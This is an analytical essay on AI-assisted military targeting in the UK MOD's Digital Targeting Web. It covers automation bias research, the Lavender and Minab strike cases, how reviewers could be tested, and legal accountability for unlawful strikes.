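Software can enforce only rules that someone can state exactly. It can check whether a target is within 200 metres of a hospital, but not whether the expected civilian harm is "excessive in relation to the military advantage". For example, the enemy may be using a mobile phone mast to control drones, which could make it a lawful target, but friendly troops and local civilians may depend on the same mast. The software could flag every mast for review, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether an attack was lawful. The checks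 also depend on accurate data. If a clinic opened last week and is not on the map, the software will not block the strike, and the captain may take this as a sign that someone has checked.

Somebody also has to control changes to the rules. If a distance in the rules is cut from 200 metres to 50 during a difficult week, the change may affect more people than any single strike, so a lawyer should approve it.

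The second safeguard is the "immutable audit trail", a record that nobody can alter. It might show which pictures the software used, what it recommended, who approved the attack and when. If a strike killed people at the clinic, investigators could see that the captain had the recommendation on his screen for four seconds. They could also look for patterns, such as an officer accepting 300 recommendations in a row.

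These records would be most useful if someone examined them routinely, not only after a scandal. The MOD's recent record gives little reason to expect this, since its own study found no central register of civilian harm. Even with routine review, a log can show that the captain opened the drone video but not whether he understood it.

In the second half of the book, the MOD says it wants to add new software quickly, "without having to rely on long and process driven assurance". To keep the system safe as it changes, automated checks would continuously review updates and report their effects to a duty holder, the person responsible for the risk. The system would keep the evidence for later scrutiny. The checks could catch a known fault, such as mistaking farm trailers for launchers, on the day of the update. But the duty holder would be relying on software to check other software, and would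 need enough knowledge and staff to challenge a favourable result.

Another risk is that poor communications could delay updates to the no-strike list. When a unit has only a weak link to headquarters, the MOD wants the system to send data about imminent threats first and hold the rest until the connection improves. News that a village clinic has reopened is not an imminent threat, so it could be held back while the coordinates of a launcher next door are sent immediately. The MOD could avoid this by giving no-strike updates the same priority as targets.

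Users may also forget how to operate a system they rarely use and that changes between exercises. The MOD wants designs that reduce this "skill fade", and training that matches the current software. It acknowledges the difficulty of making a training version that resembles the real one without containing its most secret information. Operators may therefore practise on tidier data than they would see in a war, and learn to trust the software more than they should.

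### The launcher near the clinic again

The example of the missile launcher in the village involved eleven decisions, some before the brigadier's strike and some after. The MOD has not published a new sequence of decisions for the Digital Targeting Web, and Tollast and colleagues found that even people who work in targeting disagreed about how their roles would change. The table shows what could happen if forces used the tools the MOD has asked for, along with software to estimate civilian harm.

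| Decision | What software might do | What happens to the human step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report the vehicle | Scan every satellite picture and flag possible launchers | Vanishes for anything the software does not flag |
| 2. Nominate it as a target | Create the entry and rank it | Shrinks to accepting or rejecting the entry |
| 3. Validate it | Compare its position with the no-strike and restricted lists | Shrinks, and vanishes if no board meets |
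| 4. Confirm what it is | Send a drone and compare the video with known launchers | Remains, but shrinks if the officer sees only a score |
| 5. Give legal advice | Apply rules that lawyers approved earlier | Shrinks for routine targets, and should remain beside a clinic |
| 6. Check political limits | Compare the strike with limits written as code | Shrinks to the unusual cases |
| 7. Estimate civilian harm | Calculate likely casualties for each weapon | Shrinks to checking the data |
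| 8. Choose a weapon | Recommend the best match | Shrinks to accepting or changing it |
| 9. Approve the strike | Present a recommendation | Remains |
| 10. Hold fire if things change | Watch for people and alert the crew | Remains if someone can see the village and stop the weapon |
| 11. Assess the result | Compare pictures from before and after | Remains, especially for civilian harm |

In this version the brigadier still makes the decision, but she has fewer people to question. In the original case, an intelligence officer had watched the vehicle and a specialist had worked out how many people would be in the clinic at three in the morning. If software did both jobs, she might have only an operator to question, who had seen the same screen as she had. The operator could tell her the score but might not be able to explain why it was so high.

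The first decision changes the most. An analyst can examine only some of the pictures from a large front, so software that scans all of them may well find launchers that people would have missed. It may also flag things that are merely unusual. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story about a strike by an advanced military, algorithms look for changes in satellite pictures and mark a disused community centre because unmarked trucks keep coming and going. Such trucks could be carrying weapons or food. In the village, ambulances arriving at a newly opened clinic might look just as suspicious, and a busy operator would have to remember that unusual activity isn't necessarily military.

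Automatic tasking could unintentionally weaken the tenth decision. The surveillance drone's operator saw the stretcher at 02:58, just before the strike. If the system had sent the drone at 02:50 to look at a newly detected air-defence radar 15 kilometres away, the crew would have fired without seeing the stretcher. The system would already have classed the launcher as a confirmed target that needed no more attention. A rule that keeps a sensor on any target near civilians until the weapon lands could prevent this, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

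The MOD wants to pass British targeting data "direct to allied effector based on prioritisation", so an enemy launcher's coordinates could go to another country's artillery. That country may have different limits on civilian harm or a different no-strike list. Tollast and colleagues warn that one force may see a risk to civilians where an unconnected allied system lists a legitimate target. Connecting the systems would help only if warnings about civilian sites, such as clinics, were sent with the coordinates. It should also be clear which country's commander approves the strike, but the Challenge Book does not specify this.

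These tools could also improve the strike. Software might find a photograph of the clinic's new sign that the analyst had missed, or compare six weapons in the time a specialist needs for one. The brigadier would probably make a better decision with these tools if the staff still had all of Monday, but there is a danger that headquarters would give her less time.

### "Human by exception"

On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on slides containing the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". In August, Tollast and colleagues had quoted a nearly identical phrase, with "automation" instead of "autonomous", from slides for a March 2026 industry day on the Digital Targeting Web. They described it as one of the strategic principles of the Defence Targeting Enterprise, the part of the MOD responsible for those slides.

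"Automation" usually means that a machine does a set task, such as converting an ally's coordinates into a British format. A person doesn't need to approve each conversion. "Autonomous" suggests a system that acts on its own judgement, and in a presentation about targeting, many readers would assume that the system chooses what to strike.

The 2022 policy makes human involvement compulsory, and slides for companies cannot change that. The principle contradicts the policy if "by default" covers the approval of attacks, but is compatible with it if the phrase covers only the work leading up to approval, a meaning close to "assume automation" in the Challenge Book. The second reading seems more likely for a programme that handles so much data. But the phrase does not state that limit, and after Al Carns's remarks in May about taking the human out of the loop "when required", the MOD could hardly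 expect everyone to choose the narrower reading.

Even the mild version has a weakness, because something has to recognise the exceptions. A system might refer a case to a person when its confidence is low or the target is near a listed building. This misses wrong results that the software rates with high confidence. The Patriot computer, for example, did not flag the British Tornado as a doubtful case. A better arrangement would also have people check a random sample of high-confidence results, giving them a chance to notice such errors.

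Officials also seem to disagree about how much is changing. One senior policymaker told Tollast and colleagues that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. That may be true of the written policy, since the approval rules in JSP 900 and NATO doctrine remain in force, but it is harder to believe that practice is fundamentally the same if people are to take part only by exception.

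### Whether legal checks can speed up an attack

The same slides contained another principle, that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tempo is the pace at which a force acts. Tollast and colleagues wrote that the principle "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards", which by their nature slow a force down. They compared it to expecting friction to speed up a moving object. Automating a legal review or a security check makes it shorter, but it is still an extra step that takes time.

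A lawful force has to check its targets, so the useful comparison is between checking early and checking late, rather than between a check and none. Suppose a lawyer needs 20 minutes to advise on each strike against a mobile launcher, and 30 launchers appear in a day. The advice takes ten hours. If the lawyer instead spends two hours beforehand working out when such strikes are lawful, and then needs two minutes to confirm that each case fits, the total is three hours. The advance work makes the force faster and leaves the lawyer more time for difficult cases, such as a launcher beside a clinic.

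This is the best defence of the principle, and forces already do something like it when they prepare no-strike lists and rules of engagement. Early checks can also prevent other delays, because a commander who knows that engineers have tested the software in snow does not have to stop during a blizzard to wonder whether it works. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, makes a related case, urging allied governments to agree which judgements should stay human before they fully integrate these systems, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. For instance, software that finds targets in surveillance video could also search it for children.

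The defence does not justify the words "not constrain it", however. In the example, the lawyer's two-minute review is useful only because it can stop an attack, and a refusal slows the force down. If managers judged lawyers by whether they accelerated tempo, the lawyers would have a reason to approve doubtful strikes. MOD policy officials used better wording when they told Tollast and colleagues that they wanted to raise the speed and capacity of targeting "while maintaining quality", which at least allows for the possibility that these aims can conflict.

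Advance checks also go out of date. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* discusses a strike on a school during the 2026 war with Iran that reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, mainly children. It quotes a Bloomberg investigation into how American staff had matched potential targets against a library of sites. This took weeks or months in earlier conflicts, but staff finished in days and had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. A library saves time only if people keep it current, because a building that was a base when an analyst added it may have become something else.

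Lawyers can decide in advance that a missile launcher is a military objective, but they cannot know whether stretcher-bearers will be near it when it is attacked.

Some people in British defence doubt that such care is worth the delay. Several practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that rigorous legal and ethical safeguards were an unacceptable risk when the enemy ignored them. The slides also referred to a goal of "XX targets in XX time", with the numbers left blank. A force that measures itself this way will count a hit on the launcher as a success, but it will count an operator's decision to hold fire for ten minutes as a delay unless someone also records her reason.

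## Whether approval by a human is a real decision

The case for human approval depends on the approver noticing and refusing bad recommendations. In a recent experiment, people with military training did this more often than civilians, but still accepted some errors they could have caught. Sometimes an approver has little chance of catching the error, as seems to have been the case before an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

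### What an approver needs

In the earlier example from a larger war, a captain had 90 seconds to decide, based on a score of 94 per cent, whether to approve a strike on a missile launcher. To make a real decision, he would need enough time, independent information, competence and the freedom to refuse.

How much time a person needs before approving an attack depends on what they have to find out. Ninety seconds may be plenty to check live video of a launcher in an empty field, but it is probably too short to find out who uses a building next to the target.

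Information is independent if the software neither selected nor produced it. If the captain sees only the picture the software used for its score, he can judge whether the vehicle looks like a launcher, but not whether a clinic stands just outside the frame. A live drone feed or a report from a soldier nearby would give him something to compare with the recommendation.

Competence includes knowing the software's usual mistakes as well as the law and the enemy's equipment. A captain who knows that the program confuses snow-covered farm trailers with launchers will check suspected launchers more carefully when there is snow.

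An operator can have the option to reject a target without being free to refuse it. If he must explain each refusal in writing but can approve with one click, he has a reason to approve doubtful targets.

A force has to provide all four, because more of one seldom makes up for a lack of another. An hour would not help the captain much if he spent it looking at the same outdated picture.

### What experiments show about people and AI advice

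Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should prompt doubt. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) looked for both mistakes in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 the cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten trials, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After a cadet answered, an adviser usually recommended an answer, and the cadet could then switch. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and made its advice right or wrong at random. They compared the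 cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

On the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the answer for themselves, civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. These figures understate how readily both groups accepted wrong advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers' statistical model estimated that when the AI was wrong, civilians switched in 18.2 per cent of trials and cadets in 8.3 per cent, or about one in 12.

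It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped, but accept that they could not prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct when practising. The civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for this, but the groups differed in other ways. The cadets took the test three years later, when more people had used AI tools, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They were students looking at still pictures, so the results may not apply to an experienced officer in a headquarters under fire.

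The cadets also switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. A force that exaggerated its test results could therefore mislead even well-trained operators.

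Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted participants as rejecting the advice if they did not change their answer. They describe including only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the 1,592 trials counted for civilians are close to the total expected if trials in which the AI agreed were included too. That total would be 1,560 if 702 civilians each saw five easy pictures and received AI advice on four-ninths of them. The 45 per cent may therefore include people who were right from the start, agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer.

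Earlier experiments were less reassuring. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemies from civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill them. When a robot adviser disagreed at random, participants reversed their decisions in most cases and became substantially less accurate. They faced considerable uncertainty, which makes taking advice more understandable, but targeting staff often do too. The 702 civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), which found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to rely on it too much. A one-day course could therefore make operators more confident without making them much better at spotting errors.

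Experts seem to resist automation bias better when they do their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and gave them problems in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no bias used experts on suitable tasks. This is encouraging, because targeting staff are experts and know that lives depend on their work. But the survey suggests that the online workers did badly partly because they wanted to finish as many tasks as possible. An officer with 300 recommendations to clear before the end of a shift might start working the same way.

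More accurate software can make the problem worse. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more of these errors when their software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct identifications in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Screen design can help. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple, or too hard to follow, can increase misplaced trust. On this evidence, the captain's screen should show him the drone video and ask him to identify the vehicle before it shows the 94 per cent score. The West Point cadets also answered before they saw the advice, which may have helped them resist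 bad advice, but the researchers did not test the reverse order.

People can also do worse by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

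Software also lets fewer people do the same work. With the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the American company Palantir, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison covers how quickly and accurately the corps could process targets, but not whether assisted staff are better at noticing civilians. Tollast and colleagues point to a "dearth of detailed public data" on whether the checks in recent digital targeting have been good enough.

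### How many reviewers a force would need

The European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day did not say who would check them. The table gives the hours of review needed for three daily totals of targets, with the number of eight-hour shifts in brackets, rounded up. It assumes one person reviews each target and reviewers take no breaks.

| Time per target | 1,000 targets | 1,500 targets | 3,000 targets |
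|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours (1) | 8.3 hours (2) | 16.7 hours (3) |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours (5) | 50 hours (7) | 100 hours (13) |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours (21) | 250 hours (32) | 500 hours (63) |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours (63) | 750 hours (94) | 1,500 hours (188) |

The middle column matches a figure that Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, an American officer in Europe, gave Army Times (2026). He thought a European war might require the US Army to process more than 1,500 targets a day, which he called "beyond the human scope". It is not obvious that this applies to approving the targets, since 32 officers could give each one ten minutes, though it may apply to finding them and compiling the files. Even the 63 officers that the European general would need are far fewer than the 2,000 people in the old Iraq cell.

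The danger is that a force will use software to cut its staff and then expect those who remain to do the reviewing as well. If a cell of 20 people divided 3,000 targets between them and did nothing else for an eight-hour shift, they would have 3 minutes 12 seconds per target. If three of them, including a lawyer and a specialist in civilian harm, had to review each target separately, each would have just over a minute per target.

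A force can save time by giving easy targets less attention. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 are military vehicles in open country, which need two minutes each, and 300 are close to civilians and need half an hour each. The total is 240 hours, or 30 shifts, less than half the time needed to spend ten minutes on every target. But this works only if someone sorts the targets correctly, because a school that a database lists as a naval base would get only two minutes.

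### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described an Israeli system called Lavender, relying on interviews with six intelligence officers. Lavender reportedly rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and marked up to 37,000 of them as suspects. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

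If those figures are right, the system had wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and the check would have spared only the women among them. Twenty seconds may be enough to tell whether a recorded voice is a man's or a woman's, but it is too short to establish whether a man is a fighter.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, write that reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept.

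The officers spoke anonymously and the military had an interest in denying their claims, so it remains uncertain how long a typical review took. But the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer is not much more comforting. If commanders decide that a weak match justifies an attack, a conscientious reviewer who confirms the weak match has followed orders. Giving the reviewer more time would change little, because commanders have already decided how much doubt is acceptable.

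Scholars disagree about how far the software is to blame. Tollast and colleagues describe one group who think such systems do whatever a military's habits allow, and who point to Israel's tolerance of high civilian harm before it had these tools. Others think the technology carries its own risks. Both could be right, since a permissive rule does more damage when software can apply it to thousands of people.

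### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Other counts are higher. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths.

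The school's site had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. For years, the school had been walled off from the base, with separate entrances, and it had its own website. The main American intelligence database still listed the site as military.

The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but, as far as public reporting shows, had not published its findings by 4 December 2026. The findings are therefore known only through officials who spoke anonymously. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame. In October, officials described the inquiry as nearly complete, while the Pentagon called it "ongoing", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

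In March, sources told the New York Times of a preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Futurism repeats this and adds that officials called the strike "human error". A week later, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* noted that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the area was military unless they compared current satellite pictures with older ones.

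Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, published in October, gave AI a larger role. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to check the more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours. Nobody from the teams that assess civilian harm had reviewed the site.

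Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and these have reportedly found some anomalies.

These accounts can all be true. The database was wrong, people had failed to correct it, and some of those who used it trusted software to detect the error. The evidence that AI nominated the school is much weaker. According to The Decoder, Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude helps to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted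 ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concluded in October that the available reporting did not establish that an AI system had independently decided to attack the school. Even if Maven did put the school on the list, it may simply have repeated the database error.

Some staff at Central Command reportedly relied on Maven and seem to have taken the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong. This resembles a kind of automation bias that psychologists call an error of omission. The West Point experiment, in which cadets erred by following wrong advice, could not measure this kind of error. It is harder to guard against because the screen shows nothing to question.

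Evidence that could have saved the school existed, but not where reviewers would see it. NDTV reports that American analysts noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. A commercial satellite picture from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Targeting staff reportedly used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture, and a published inquiry should explain the discrepancy.

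Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. That may well have been true at Minab, but it did not protect the school, because the people with that authority were apparently deciding whether to strike a Guard Corps base. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House rejected that finding.

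### A requirement that someone could test

The 2022 policy has no criteria for how much human involvement a context requires, so an inspector has no standard for judging a particular approval. The MOD could keep the policy's wording and still set measurable conditions for each system, including those it connects through the Digital Targeting Web.

A first step could be to require that the approver of a strike on a fixed site see the date of the newest picture, at least one source that the software did not produce, and perhaps every known civilian building nearby. The system could block approval if the picture were more than, say, a week old. A seven-year-old image would exceed almost any limit. Someone would also have to search the databases that are not connected to the main one, since the 2019 remarks about Minab would not have been found otherwise.

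Dstl's researchers proposed testing whether operators have time to stop an attack. The MOD could test approvals in a similar way, gradually shortening the time allowed until trained officers begin to miss known errors. If officers needed four minutes per target, none should receive more than 15 targets an hour. At 3,000 targets a day, review would take 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts.

Refusal rates are useful but hard to interpret without knowing how many recommendations were wrong. Suppose officers refuse 30 of 3,000 recommendations. If the software made 30 mistakes, they may have caught them all, but if it made 150, they approved at least 120 of them. A minimum refusal rate would not help, because officers could meet it by rejecting valid targets.

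A better method is to plant errors in exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught all of 59 planted errors, the MOD could be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than one in 20 errors of that kind, because reviewers who missed one in 20 would have less than a 5 per cent chance of catching them all (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Reviewers who accepted errors as often as the West Point cadets did would have less than a 1 per cent chance. In some of the planted cases, the software should give no warning and the only clue should be in another source.

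During operations, auditors outside the targeting staff would need to examine a random sample of approvals, using the permanent record that the MOD has asked companies to build. They should also check what happened to officers who refused approval. If those officers received worse appraisals or lost their posts, other officers would soon learn to approve.

A crew facing an incoming missile can't wait out a fixed four-minute minimum, so the MOD could set a different standard for emergencies, as "context-appropriate" is supposed to allow, and require commanders to record when and why they used it. Publishing the minimums could also help an enemy, who could move its launchers every three minutes if it knew that every approval took four. The MOD could keep the figures classified and let cleared inspectors check them, while publishing how many planted errors its reviewers had missed.

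## Who answers for an unlawful strike

If a reviewer misses an error and a strike kills civilians, somebody should have to answer for it. This is one of the main reasons for keeping people involved in attacks, because a court can punish a person but not a weapon. Luke Pollard, minister for defence readiness and industry, said in a parliamentary answer that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force, UA.News reported in December 2026 in *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

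Involving a person makes it easier to work out whom to question. Tollast and colleagues explain that someone with the right authority must accept the risk to civilians before an attack goes ahead. But most war crimes depend on what the attacker intended or knew, so an officer who honestly relied on bad software will usually be innocent. The state may argue that it did nothing unlawful either.

### The officer who approved the strike

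Suppose the captain in the earlier example approves a strike after 90 seconds, trusting a score of 94 per cent. The supposed launcher is actually a mobile X-ray lorry parked at the clinic, and the strike kills nine patients. The software's training pictures included no such lorries, and the captain could not have known this from his screen.

The International Criminal Court Act 2001 makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch one knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under the Act, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The captain meant to destroy a launcher and did not know about the patients, so he committed neither crime.

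The Geneva Conventions Act 1957 may cover slightly more conduct. It applies to grave breaches of Additional Protocol I, which include "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack. The ICRC's 1987 commentary interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but not ordinary carelessness. If the captain knew that the program often mistook lorries for launchers and approved the strike without looking at the available drone video, prosecutors could argue that he was reckless. No British targeting case seems to have settled the point.

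It is fair to be more lenient with an officer who could not check a strike before approving it than with one who chose not to. But this leniency also makes officers harder to convict when their force gives them less information about the strikes they approve.

The same problem arose in a German case where the information came from a person. On 4 September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base at Kunduz in Afghanistan, ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. An informant had reported that only insurgents were there, but villagers had come to collect fuel. The bombing killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. The pilots had suggested flying low over the crowd first to scatter it, but Klein declined. German federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed that no civilians were present. A captain who trusted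 a score of 94 per cent could offer the same defence.

### Commanders and service discipline

Command responsibility extends to crimes a commander should have known about. Under section 65 of the 2001 Act, military commanders answer for war crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that those forces were committing or about to commit such crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them investigated.

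Section 65 of the International Criminal Court Act 2001 makes a commander liable only if someone under their command has committed an offence. If a captain is innocent because software misled him, his brigadier is not liable under that section. The software cannot be the offender, because it cannot form the intent that a war crime requires. Section 65 is better suited to a brigadier who learns that her officers are approving strikes they know to be unlawful and does nothing. Parliament could create a similar offence for commanders who ignore a weapon's known errors, but the Act does not contain one.

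Service discipline requires less fault. The Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently, with a maximum sentence of two years. The captain might be guilty if his orders told him to watch the drone video and he forgot. The brigadier might be guilty if she gave her officers 90 seconds per target after tests had shown that they needed four minutes. A captain who followed a sensible procedure and had no way of discovering the fault would have a defence to this charge too.

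Military discipline also does not apply to many of the people who shaped the result. The civilian engineers who chose the training images are not normally subject to service law. If their company sold the MOD a faulty program, it would be more likely to face a contract dispute than a trial.

### The responsibility of the state

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for breaches if the case demands it. Britain could not avoid this responsibility by blaming the captain, a supplier or the software. Holding Britain responsible would not require proof that an individual had committed a crime.

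State responsibility still requires a breach, however, and many of the rules on attacks depend on what the attacker could reasonably have known. Britain could argue that the captain took every feasible precaution and that the deaths were not unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake means that the state kept to the law or only excuses the person who made the mistake. In 2016, Germany's highest civil court rejected compensation claims over the Kunduz strike, partly because it found that Klein could not have recognised that civilians were present. The German government had paid families without accepting legal liability, as the United States did for the victims of Iran Air Flight 655.

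The families at the clinic would do better to argue that Britain should be judged by what its forces knew collectively. The captain could not have known about the X-ray lorries, but the testers may have known that the training pictures included few civilian vehicles. If the MOD had this information and gave the captain a screen that did not show it, it could hardly claim to have done everything feasible. This makes state responsibility the most promising basis for a claim when software causes the error, although the families would still need a court willing to hear them. English courts recognise combat immunity, which blocks many negligence claims about decisions in battle.

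### A duty to investigate

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on the right to life, can require a state to investigate a death effectively and independently before anyone has shown that the strike was unlawful. But the Convention applies only within a state's jurisdiction, which is hard to establish when a missile kills someone abroad.

In *Al-Skeini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights decided that Britain owed an investigation to the families of Iraqis who died during its security operations in Basra. In *Georgia v Russia (II)* (2021), it found that Russia had no jurisdiction over deaths during the active phase of the fighting but still had a duty to investigate them. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v Russia* (2025), it took a broader view of jurisdiction over planned attacks.

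The court also considered the Kunduz strike, in a case brought by Abdul Hanan, whose two sons died in it. In 2021 it held that Germany had a duty to investigate, partly because only German authorities could prosecute German soldiers for the strike, and found that Germany's investigation had been adequate. Britain normally keeps similar control over prosecuting its own troops, so a British strike could well trigger the same duty, depending on the facts.

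Investigators of the captain's strike would have to look beyond the captain, because he could explain that he trusted the score but not why it was so high. Aviv Bar Zohar, writing for the Ukrainian outlet Novyny.LIVE, wants investigators of autonomous weapons to identify the last meaningful human decision, then compare what the weapon was allowed to do with what it did. He would also ask what the manufacturer knew about the weapon's weaknesses. In the clinic case, investigators would need the exact software version that ran that day, which engineers may have replaced the following week. The permanent record that the MOD wants companies to build would help only if it included that version.

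### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame. In "Killer Robots" (2007), he imagined a weapon that bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons its makers could not have predicted. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong target. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

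The usual reply is that the commander who deploys the weapon is answerable. An artillery officer who fires unreliable shells beside a village is responsible for the harm they cause. Likewise, a commander who deploys a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour has taken a serious risk with other people's lives. This reply answers Sparrow's example well, but it is less convincing when a weapon has passed thousands of tests and then fails in a way nobody had seen, because the commander had good reason to trust it.

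How large the gap is depends on why the software failed. The table gives several versions of the strike on the clinic.

| What went wrong | Who might answer for it |
|---|---|
| The captain knew about the fault and ignored a video showing a red cross | The captain, in a criminal court or through service discipline |
| Testers found the fault but left it out of the instructions | The testers, and anyone who accepted the risk without asking for their results |
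| The brigadier allowed 90 seconds although tests showed that officers needed four minutes | The brigadier, for her own negligence |
| Six people each made a small mistake | Perhaps the state, but probably none of the six in a criminal court |
| Nobody could reasonably have discovered the fault beforehand | No individual, and perhaps not the state |

The last case is an accident of a kind that happened before AI. A shell with a hidden defect can hit a school without anyone being at fault. The fourth case is more worrying because complex software needs many people to collect data, label it, test the program and set its limits. Their combined mistakes could kill nine patients even though no single person did enough wrong to justify a conviction.

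State responsibility would partly fill this gap. The state could pay compensation and admit that the attack was wrong, but this would not punish anyone and so would do less to deter a careless brigadier. Ministers can also lose their jobs over a strike, though Tollast and colleagues expect them to bear the political consequences of actions "outside their control".

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute, an international law centre in The Hague, is more concerned about weapons that work without any link to an operator. The institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026) summarises an article in which he argues that current treaty proposals do not settle who answers when human control is absent. One of his examples is a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier. The drones' manufacturer told an interviewer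 that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area.

That example may leave a smaller gap in responsibility than the captain's strike. Anyone who launches a swarm knowing that it will kill everything in an area has much of the knowledge that criminal law requires. If they knew civilians were there, they could hardly claim that the software made the decision. The captain was more closely involved because he approved a particular target, but he knew much less about what he was attacking.

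Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, also treats responsibility in war as remaining human. But she wants people to ask whether their present conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what would make a weapon legally compliant. Clear rules on blame would not answer her question, because a force could keep perfect records of who approved each strike and still kill more people every year.

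### When the approver takes the blame

There is also a risk of blaming the captain too much. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an accident involving an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the system's designers.

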